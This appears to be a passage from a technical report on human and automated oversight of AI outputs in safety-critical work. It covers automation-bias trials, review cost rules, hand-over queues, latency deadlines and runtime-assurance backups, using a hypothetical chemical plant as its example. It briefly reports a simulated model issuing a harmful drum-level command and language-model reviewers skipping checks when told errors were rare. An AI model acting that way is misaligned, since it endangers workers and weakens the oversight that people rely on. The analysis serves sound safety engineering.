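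Three physicians scored the answers for diagnosis, evidence and proposed next steps without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases when the advice contained errors.

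These averages cover all six cases. If the inserted errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the adjusted loss on the three altered cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so not everyone saw the errors. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show whether the physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with no advice.

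An older experiment, from 2023, found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. According to Sánchez's review, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestions were correct and 20% when they were incorrect. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists may have been less careful than usual because no patient was waiting for the result.

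Review of that quality would be far too weak for the chemical plant. If its engineers caught 46% of the ten dangerous answers a year, 5.4 a year would still reach technicians, compared with the managers' limit of 0.1.

### Evidence that review can work

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. A trial of 105,934 women compared the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with one supported by AI. The software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most examinations then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

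| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. In the last two years' follow-up, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, the difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance. Sánchez adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless tumours the screening found.

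The radiologists had the whole image, specialist training and the authority to disagree with the software, which is most of what a reviewer needs. But the trial compared two complete procedures, so its results don't show how often a radiologist overruled a wrong mark. Dratsch and colleagues' finding could therefore hold in the same clinics, as long as the software was wrong rarely enough for its benefits to outweigh the harm.

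Adding a person to an AI system gives mixed results across many kinds of work. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. As Fraser (2026) summarises in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the combination did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining them helped when people were better at the task than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. These findings can guide where to use human review. An engineer who knows the plant's pumps better than the assistant does can improve the isolation procedures it drafts, while someone who knows less is likely to approve errors and reject correct answers.

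People sometimes reject good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate automation bias by using the wrong participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

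The pattern is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the studies differ in much more than their participants, and the survey's categories add up to ten studies instead of nine. The two trials that found large effects, by Qazi and colleagues and by Dratsch and colleagues, tested experts on the kind of work they do every day. Expertise probably reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

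In two more recent experiments, people followed wrong AI advice fairly rarely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure didn't change how often they followed wrong advice, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

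The 7% understates how often experts follow wrong advice, because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the advice was right. If the advice had been wrong in a quarter of the assessments, experts would have followed it in 27% of those cases. In both experiments, people committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have reduced the bias.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is reassuring but limited. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. The physicians evidently weren't copying the assessments wholesale, but they could still have accepted an occasional false statement, which this comparison would probably miss.

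### Plant operators, pilots and drivers

In the formaldehyde experiment, one of the four groups also had an AI system that detected the fault, predicted its consequences and suggested a short list of steps. In the two easier scenarios, this group reacted faster and performed better overall than a group with the same screens but no AI. In the alarm flood, the hardest scenario, the AI made no significant difference to errors. Amazu and colleagues varied the level of support, not whether the advice was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether operators would have followed a false diagnosis.

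A situation closer to a hallucination arose in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), which tested systems that help pilots choose an airport when they can't land at their destination. In one scenario, the AI did not consider air traffic, and Hanover was a poor choice because it was running out of capacity. In the group that saw the AI's recommendations, only two pilots thought of the traffic, and both rejected the advice. The numbers are too small to give an error rate. Nothing on the screen was false, so to notice the omission, pilots had to think of the traffic themselves.

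Drivers have much less time than pilots planning a diversion. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when an automated car prompted them to and there was no emergency. At 54 km/h, a car would cover the 250-metre approach to the junction in Nascimento and colleagues' experiment in less than 17 seconds.

Take-over time is measured from the moment the car requests that the driver take over. If the perception system misses a crossing car, it may not trigger a request, so the driver must notice the danger unprompted and then act. Designers who use measured take-over times to justify relying on a driver must add the time needed to notice the danger, which could be longer than the take-over itself. In a process plant, noticing and acting may take minutes and still be fast enough. Participants in the alarm-flood experiment had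 to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes, the time assumed for a colleague in the field to repair the fault.

The tendency to accept plausible advice, seen in the medical studies, probably carries over to maintenance work, since experiments have also found it in online workers and military cadets, although some studies of experts found none. The percentages from the medical studies don't carry over, because errors were much more common there. In the ChatGPT trial, half of one group's recommendations contained errors, whereas the maintenance assistant's answers are false 2% of the time and dangerous 0.1% of the time. A person who finds an error every few minutes stays alert more easily than one who finds a dangerous error every five weeks. On the other hand, many engineering facts have an authoritative record. A technician can look up a set pressure in seconds, while a physician with an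 unusual case has no register of correct diagnoses. A plant should therefore measure its own reviewers' detection rate rather than use one from medicine.

### Do AI drafts anchor safety engineers?

Anchoring means that people's later judgements shift towards a first suggestion. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the effect of an AI draft on a hazard analysis and offers a mathematical model of it.

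Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of a system's hazards and an AI model working alone would find 65%. If the engineer reviews the model's draft, three things reduce the chance of finding the other 35%:

- The draft narrows the range of hazards that come to mind, leaving 80% of the engineer's usual range.
- Checking the draft's entries takes 70% of the effort, leaving 30% for new ideas.
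- The engineer drops some new ideas because the AI did not have them, and keeps 70%.

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. If managers also cut the time by 40% because the draft took only minutes, the engineer finds 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or 8.6%, of the hazards missing from the draft. The total is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

so the engineer and the AI together find fewer hazards than the engineer would alone. Siddique's formula implies that the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards by itself before this arrangement matched the engineer (the paper gives 74%, which doesn't follow from its own formula).

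In the alternative, the engineer makes a complete list first and then asks the AI what is missing. Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's list reduces the AI's ability to find other hazards to 70% of its usual level, and that the engineer accepts 70% of its good suggestions. The total becomes

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

This calculation gives the engineer the full time, although Siddique says that time cuts would affect the engineer's first list too. Applying the same cut to both arrangements changes the comparison:

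| Arrangement | Hazards found with full time | Hazards found with 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer lists hazards, AI adds to them | 90% | 67% |

On these assumptions, writing the list first adds 20 percentage points if the engineer has time to do it properly and nothing if managers take that time away. Siddique also calculates 88% for three engineers and an AI working separately and then combining their lists. This figure is lower than 90% only because it subtracts 12 points for hazards that everyone overlooks, which the other calculations don't do.

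Siddique states that nobody has measured these parameters in real safety work, so the model is a better reason to run an experiment than to draw a conclusion. The closest measurement comes from the label audits, where seeing a suggested class made annotators more likely to choose it. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) notes that automatically generated tests often save time but find fewer naturally occurring faults than tests designed by experienced engineers. A tester who only reviews generated tests could miss the same faults.

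However, engineers have blind spots too. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that a language model can counter an engineer's confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. This is a good reason to consult a model, but not to consult it first.

### Comparing the remedies

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has some of the best support. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this and similar techniques, known as cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that people use AI more appropriately, and decide more accurately, when they form a hypothesis and then check it against the AI. However, people then have to do the work themselves as well as review the AI's. The technique also does little for a technician who consults the assistant because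 they don't know the answer. In that case, a reviewing engineer has to answer first.

**Ratings from other models.** In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of a different remedy. In it, 72 physicians, all with AI training, assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The design partly resembles that of the earlier trial, but this time both groups could see the flawed recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The score averaged ratings from three language models of different families.

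Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be substantial or hardly noticeable. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. Its result also can't be subtracted from the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, because that trial used a different model.

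If all three rating models read a passage about the wrong valve, the traffic light may turn green for a wrong answer and give the technician another reason not to check it. Each model should therefore do its own search of the plant's records.

Where errors are rare, showing reviewers the benchmark figure could make them check less. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts of which 30% contained errors. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the percentages may not apply to people, but people would be tempted to reason the same way. At the plant, the true rate for isolation steps is three dangerous answers in 1,000.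 Displaying "99.7% safe" beside each procedure would be accurate but would make checking seem pointless.

**Explanations.** The evidence on explanations is contradictory. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Their form also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model showed its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, although a familiar format to physicians, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. In the RV-117 case, a fluent paragraph about relief valves would not help the technician, but a picture of the whole datasheet page would show "RV-171" at the top and make the mistake easy to see.

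A second reviewer helps if they work independently of the first. If each of two engineers catches 90% of dangerous answers and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both. But if the second engineer sees the first one's signature, they may sign with little checking of their own. Two engineers who consult the same wrong drawing will also make the same mistake. The Swedish trial shows that a second person isn't always necessary, since the AI-supported procedure found more cancers overall even though only one radiologist read most of the examinations.

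**Seeded errors.** A plant can measure how many errors reviewers catch by slipping known false answers into their work. No other remedy here measures this directly. If reviewers catch all of 50 seeded errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6% on the share they miss. As with fault injection, this holds only if the seeds resemble real errors, and *Counting the Bandages* cites work showing that seeded defects can overstate detection. Software must withdraw every seeded answer after the review, whatever the reviewer decides, so that none reaches a technician.

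Seeding should also keep reviewers more alert, but perhaps only slightly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate shown, its expected reward would be 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, so bids fell by much less than the evidence suggested.

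The evidence for rotating people between reviewing and other work is indirect. People become less vigilant when they are tired or have heavy caseloads, and their skills can fade. Sánchez describes a study in which physicians found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the drop. Still, a plant that relies on engineers to catch the assistant's mistakes has good reason to make them write some procedures without it.

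The table gives estimates of how much time each remedy would add for the plant's 1,000 isolation questions a year. The times are invented and based on the assumption that an engineer needs ten minutes to work out a procedure unaided and five to check one.

| Remedy | Evidence | Extra time a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Several experiments, mostly outside engineering | 167 hours |
| Rating from other models | One randomised trial | 1 hour, at 5 seconds per rating |
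| Explanation | Mixed, depends on the form | 8 hours, at 30 seconds each |
| Second reviewer | Depends on independence | 83 hours |
| 50 seeded errors | Measures detection, uncertain effect on alertness | 17 hours, including 15 minutes to prepare each |
| Rotation | Indirect | 83 hours, for two ten-minute briefings a day on 250 days |

For isolation steps, the plant's best option is to have two engineers separately mark the isolation points on the piping diagram before opening the assistant's answer. At 15 minutes each, the two reviews take 500 hours a year. If each engineer catches 90% of dangerous answers, the number that get through falls from three a year to 0.03, still three times the limit of 0.01. If both engineers overlook the same 5% of errors, perhaps because the diagram is out of date, that number rises to 0.18. The plant therefore needs the assistant to produce fewer dangerous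 procedures in the first place, for instance by letting it choose only from approved procedures.

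## Setting hand-over rules within limits of cost and time

Having two engineers check every isolation procedure takes 500 hours a year, and isolation questions are only a tenth of what the plant's technicians ask. The plant can't check every answer about a paint code as carefully, so it needs a rule for hand-over, which means passing a decision from the AI system to a person or to a simpler, trusted backup. In setting the rule, the plant has to weigh the cost of each hand-over against the harm it is likely to prevent, and allow for cases where there is no time for one.

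### When review is worth its cost

The basic rule needs four numbers:

- p, the probability that an answer is dangerously false
- L, the expected loss if a dangerous answer reaches a technician
- c, the share of dangerous answers that a reviewer catches
- r, the cost of one review, including the cost of the delay

Without review, the expected loss per answer is pL. With review, the plant pays r and still loses (1 − c)pL on the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper option when

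r + (1 − c)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − c)pL from both sides leaves r < cpL, so review pays when

p > r/(cL)

The idea goes back to work on the "reject option", which lets a machine decline to classify an input. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and showed how the system's error rate depends on its rejection rate. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, which rejects an input when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting. With a perfect reviewer, c is 1 and the plant's rule is essentially the same as Chow's.

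Suppose one dangerous answer in ten injures someone and an injury costs $10 million, so L is $1,000,000. Reviewers catch 80% of dangerous answers. A review costs $50, made up of $20 for 15 minutes of an engineer's time and $30 for the technician's wait. The threshold is then

50 / (0.8 × 1,000,000) = 0.0000625

or one in 16,000. The maintenance assistant gives ten dangerous answers in 10,000, an average risk of 0.001, which is 16 times the threshold. Reviewing all 10,000 answers costs $500,000 a year and avoids an expected $8 million in losses.

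These figures are invented, but $50 is a plausible price for an expert's attention. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates that one expert review of a research proposal costs $54.90 in labour. Having a language model compare two proposals costs about half a cent.

The rule also gives the most the plant should pay for a review, which is cpL, or $800. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives this kind of break-even price for systems that pass a case to a person when conformal prediction leaves no candidate answer or more than one.

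The basic rule assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct answer. Turning even one correct answer in 10,000 into a dangerous one would add about $100 to the cost of each review and triple the threshold. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) includes such mistakes in its version of the rule. It also shows that handing over a group of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. In the paper's main test, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time. At the plant, an engineer who replaced the assistant's answers instead of checking them would have to make fewer than one dangerous mistake in 1,000.

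### Which answers can skip review

Since the average risk is so far above the threshold, the plant should review every answer unless it can identify a much safer group. The hypothetical uncertainty score from the monitoring example can't identify a safe enough group. Even at its most sensitive setting, it misses one of the ten dangerous answers, which leaves a risk of 0.000145 among the 6,880 answers it doesn't flag. That is more than twice the threshold, so reviewing those answers would also be worth the cost. The plant could skip them only if the score caught about 96% of dangerous answers with the same number of false alarms.

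Sorting questions by subject is more promising. If the 2,000 questions a year about the four listed hazards account for all ten dangerous answers, the plant can review only those. The cost falls to $100,000 and the avoided loss stays at $8 million. Simple software could sort the questions and send any it doesn't recognise to an engineer. The plant would still need evidence that the other 8,000 questions are safe. By the 3/n rule, it would have to run 48,000 tests without an error to show with 95% confidence that their risk is below one in 16,000.

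Yu and colleagues' results show how hard it is to estimate small risks. Their classifier uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assume that missing a warm day is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and that a false alarm is as bad as having to do three. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" therefore needs review if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" needs review if that chance exceeds 33%.

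The researchers trained a second model to estimate the risk of error from six kinds of uncertainty signal. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.869. But it cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416, and sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The second model had to estimate risks near 1% after training on 1,195 examples, and the plant's threshold is 160 times lower.

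Automated screening also loses its advantage as errors become more expensive. *DATUM* (2026), which presents a system for spatial reasoning with language models, compares several automated methods with reviewing everything. It varies the cost of a missed error from 1 to 200 times the cost of a review, while the ratio at the plant is 20,000. The automated methods cost more as this ratio rises, but the cost of reviewing everything stays the same.

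### Uncertain estimates and harms without a price

In practice, p and L are rough estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of output. A plant could set one threshold for seal materials and another for isolation steps, using the errors it has observed in each.

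The loss is often harder to estimate than the probability. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, work out a price for a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice suits. They take the average payout as $500,000 and assume that two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error. They also assume one suit per 100,000 diagnoses and one wrong diagnosis in 100. The expected payout per wrong diagnosis is then

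500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = $333

This is roughly what an error costs the doctor or the insurer, so it leaves out the harm to a patient who suffers for years from a missed illness but never sues. A plant that based L on its past compensation payments would underestimate the harm in the same way.

Zellinger and Thomson recommend trying a range of values when the true one is uncertain, because the best choice often stays the same, as it does here. At a risk of 0.001, reviewing every answer is worth the cost for any L above $62,500. If L is $1,000,000, it is worth the cost unless the true risk is less than a sixteenth of the estimate. The managers can therefore make this decision without agreeing on an exact figure.

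Some harms shouldn't have a price in this calculation. The technician who might die opening a pump doesn't share in the money saved by skipping a review, and the law may require a precaution regardless of cost. The managers should therefore apply their limits on dangerous answers first, and use the cost rule only to choose among arrangements that meet those limits.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose better safeguards reduce the risk in isolation procedures to one in 20,000, below the threshold of one in 16,000. On cost alone, the plant would stop reviewing them. But with 1,000 such questions a year, technicians would receive 0.05 dangerous procedures a year, five times the limit of 0.01, so the reviews have to continue. Reviewing all 10,000 answers is well worth the cost, but it still lets two dangerous answers through each year, twenty times the overall limit.

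### When reviewers are scarce

At 15 minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 2,500 hours, more than one engineer works in a year. If answers queue for review, each review also delays the ones behind it, so r rises. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that the best threshold changes with the length of the queue. If a backlog makes a technician wait another hour at $80, a review costs $130 and the plant's threshold rises from 0.0000625 to about 0.00016.

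In their model, the system releases an answer without review when the queue is full. This may be acceptable for a customer-service chatbot, but an assistant that handles isolation procedures should withhold the answer until an engineer is free to review it.

Saketos and colleagues also point out that only reviewed answers show whether the model was right. If the first few reviews of high-confidence answers go well by chance, the system may stop sending such answers to reviewers, and nobody will find out that many are wrong. Their algorithm avoids this by using the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the reviews so far, so it keeps requesting reviews until the evidence is strong. A plant can get similar protection by sending engineers a random sample of the answers that would otherwise skip review.

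When engineers can't check everything, they also need an order of priority. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two ways of choosing 144 answers to review from 720, half of which were wrong. One ranked answers by their risk of being wrong. The other multiplied this risk by the severity of the likely error and by how easily a reviewer could correct it. Both selected almost nothing but wrong answers. With the second ranking, however, the evidence supplied was enough to correct about 102 of them, compared with 43. (Fixed rules decided what counted as correctable, so the experiment didn't measure human reviewers.)

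The second ranking has a serious drawback for safety work. The wrong answers it left unreviewed were more severe overall, because the worst errors tended to be hard to correct. A reviewer can prevent harm by withholding a dangerous answer, even without correcting it. The plant should therefore rank answers by cpL/r, the expected loss avoided per dollar of review, and count an error as caught if the reviewer stops it.

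Queues are most likely to overflow when many cases become difficult for the same reason. In December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes to request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A burst of requests created a backlog, and some delayed responses added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that stopped cars blocked traffic and that the failure also knocked out cellular networks, which remote help depends on.

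Waymo suspended the service and later began giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but the cars also make more of these decisions without a person confirming them.

Systems that hand over every unfamiliar case can also end up handing over everything. Yu and colleagues added such a rule to their river model and applied it to ten other measuring stations, where it sent every case to review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were assumed to be perfect and unlimited in number. Anyone relying on such a rule should plan staffing for times when every case looks unfamiliar.

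### Delay as a hard limit

A plant can spend more on review, but a car can't postpone its arrival at a junction. A safeguard that finishes too late prevents nothing, however large L is.

Feakins and colleagues also measured the delay in Talk2Drive, the voice-command system for cars. They spoke 30 commands to it with each of four language models. Newer models exist, so the figures illustrate what to measure rather than what a carmaker could achieve today. The distances in the table are for a car travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second.

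| Language model | Average delay | Distance | Longest delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 51 m | 4.6 s | 128 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 86 m | 4.5 s | 126 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 101 m | 5.2 s | 145 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 486 m | 105 s | 2.9 km |

Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason before answering, such as Gemini 3 Flash Preview, are unsuitable for real-time control. They stopped testing another such model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was too slow. A faster language model would remove only part of the delay, because transcribing the speech took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, in which time the car would travel 33 to 45 metres.

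Tail latency, the delay of the slowest responses, matters more than the average because the slowest responses are the ones that miss the deadline. A system that takes one second for 99 out of 100 commands and a minute for the other has an average of 1.6 seconds, better than any model in the table, despite its minute-long delays. Averages can also rank systems in the wrong order. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much faster than GPT-5.2 on average, but its slowest response took slightly longer.

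The longest delay in a short test can't be treated as the worst case. By the 3/n rule, a test of 30 commands can't rule out that as many as one in ten commands would take longer than the slowest one observed.

Safeguards often make slow responses more common. If a model is slow 1% of the time and the system waits for ten parallel answers, at least one of them will be slow about 10% of the time. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of having a language model review the 31% of cases that a ransomware detector passed to it. The average decision time rose from 0.11 to 6.6 seconds, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of decisions finish, rose from 0.22 to 22.8 seconds. The average cost roughly doubled, while the F1 score improved by only 0.004.

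Designers can find the time available by working backwards from the harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards an obstacle 150 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. Stopping takes

27.8² / (2 × 7) = 55 metres

This leaves 95 metres, or 3.4 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes act. GPT-5.2's average delay of 3.1 seconds just fits, but its longest delay of 4.5 seconds doesn't. Drivers may also need longer than 3.4 seconds to take over, so the designers can't rely on them either.

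The vehicle therefore needs a timer. If no checked command arrives before the timer runs out, a backup takes over and the software discards any command that arrives later. Carrying out a late command could be worse than ignoring it, because the road may have changed since the driver spoke.

### What takes over when there is no time for a person

Aerospace engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* provides a framework for using it with complex functions that engineers can't fully assure in advance. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA report (Brat and Pai, 2023), describes a monitor that observes the complex function's inputs, outputs or internal steps. When the monitor detects a condition that could compromise safety, a switch disconnects the complex function and connects a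 backup that engineers have verified.

The backup can do a simpler job than the main system. A self-driving car's backup might only keep the car in its lane and slow it down, which makes it much easier to verify than a neural network that has to handle every junction. Brat and Pai recommend that the whole arrangement be simpler than the system it protects and create no hazards of its own. They add that developers who install it still have to assure the main system.

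Their requirement that the monitor keep working in conditions that make the main system fail is especially important for hallucinations. If the monitor and the planner get their list of objects from the same perception system, a pedestrian missing from that list will be missed by both. A monitor with its own radar might still detect the pedestrian. For the same reason, the plant's register check takes the valve number from the technician's question.

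A verified controller suits machines that can't simply stop. Some military aircraft carry an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which warns the pilot of an imminent crash and flies the aircraft clear if the pilot doesn't respond. If a machine can stop, a safe stop is often simpler, but designers have to decide what counts as safe. A stopped car is usually out of the way on the hard shoulder but is an obstacle in a motorway lane. For the maintenance assistant, the equivalent of a safe stop is to withhold the answer and show the technician the approved document.

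Fixed limits work without any switch. Software can cap a vehicle's speed or block any pressure above the value in the register, whatever the AI system proposes. It doesn't need to detect errors in the AI's reasoning. But a command within the limits can still be harmful, like GPT-5 nano's order to lower the level in the leaking drum at the simulated acetone plant.

### The harm done by needless stops

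A backup can be very good at preventing accidents and still intervene far too often. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the ground-collision system that NASA designed for light aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated conditions, the system protected the aircraft 98.5% of the time. But recorded position data from more than 8,000 real flights showed that it would have taken control needlessly on over 30% of them. This was especially common near airports, for example when pilots practised emergency landings or touched down briefly before taking off again. Errors in the recorded altitudes caused some of these false activations, so the rate in a real aircraft might be lower, but Hook and colleagues conclude that the system needs further tuning.

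The FAA VAIL project, run by the US aviation regulator, explains that people switch off automatic systems that constantly interfere with normal flying. Unexpected climbs can also distract or disorient a pilot. A system that protects 98.5% of the time would protect only about 66% of the time across all aircraft if a third of pilots switched it off. The project's collision system therefore does nothing unless a crash is imminent. It also disables itself if it can't verify its sensor data, because acting on a false reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

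A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash if a lorry is behind it. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that mistaken emergency braking may itself cause severe harm, so engineers have to treat the braking system as another source of danger.

Stopping a chemical plant creates a later risk, because the plant has to be restarted. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Safety Digest* cites an industry finding from the 1990s that process safety incidents are five times as frequent during start-up as during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study in which half of all such incidents at refineries happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Neither figure measures the risk of restarting after a false alarm, but both are good reasons not to treat a shutdown as harmless. When an AI system's command fails a check, the software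 can often reject the command and leave the plant running under its existing controls.

The cost rule works for stops as well. If q is the probability that the danger is real, H the harm of carrying on into it and S the harm of stopping, then a stop that reliably prevents the harm is worthwhile when

q > S/H

Suppose hitting an obstacle injures someone half the time and emergency braking injures someone once in 1,000 times. The car should then brake whenever the chance that the obstacle is real exceeds 0.001/0.5, or 0.2%. If it braked at exactly that probability, 499 of every 500 stops would be needless, and few owners would leave the system switched on.

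Designers can avoid some of this conflict by making the first response milder. Easing off the accelerator is less risky than emergency braking, and it gives a second sensor more time to confirm or rule out the obstacle. The system can delay full braking until the second sensor confirms the obstacle or the car is too close to wait any longer.

### Comparing costs and delays

The table brings together the main safeguards. An asterisk marks a figure invented for the plant.

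| Safeguard | Set-up cost | Cost per decision | Added delay | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-judged tests before release | $12,000 for 3,000 tests* | None | None | All systems |
| Answers from approved documents | $60,000 for 3,000 documents* | $0.0003 to $0.019 in model fees at August 2025 prices | A search and a longer prompt | Facts in current documents |
| Check against a register or fixed limit | Accurate records and tested code | Almost none | Almost none | Values, part numbers and tight deadlines |
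| Ten repeated answers | Questions for choosing a threshold | About ten times the model's fee | Slowest of ten answers, then a comparison | Questions with no record to check against |
| Probe of internal activity | Labelled examples, with retesting after each update | Almost none | Almost none | Models whose internal activity is accessible |
| Review by a language model | Prompt design and testing | Average cost doubled in the ransomware test | 6.5 s on average in the ransomware test, with a long tail | Decisions that can wait |
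| Review by a person | Training and staffing | $50*, or $54.90 for a research proposal | Minutes to hours | Large losses, with time to check |
| Backup controller or safe stop | Separate design and verification | Almost none until it acts | Must fit the deadline | Vehicles, robots and industrial processes |

Most of these figures come from different systems, so a designer can't add up the delays to predict how long a new system will take. Huang lists the extra work that several methods do for each answer, such as further searches or samples, but warns that the entries aren't comparable latency measurements. A team has to time the whole chain on its own equipment, including the slowest responses.

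Model fees are usually a poor place to save money. On difficult mathematics problems, Zellinger and Thomson found that slower, more expensive reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent, if delay didn't matter. When each minute of delay cost $10, these models were the better choice only once a mistake cost more than $10. Both amounts are tiny compared with the plant's $1,000,000, so the plant should use the most accurate model that meets its deadline.

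The plant should also run the cheap automatic checks before it asks an engineer to review an answer. Suppose retrieval and the register check together reduce dangerous answers about pressure limits to the managers' limit of 0.02 a year. With 500 questions about pressure limits a year, the risk per question would be one in 25,000, below the one in 16,000 at which a $50 review pays for itself. If the engineers' tests support this figure, they can stop reviewing answers about pressure limits and spend the 125 hours a year on isolation steps.

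## Judging the combined safeguards and keeping them working

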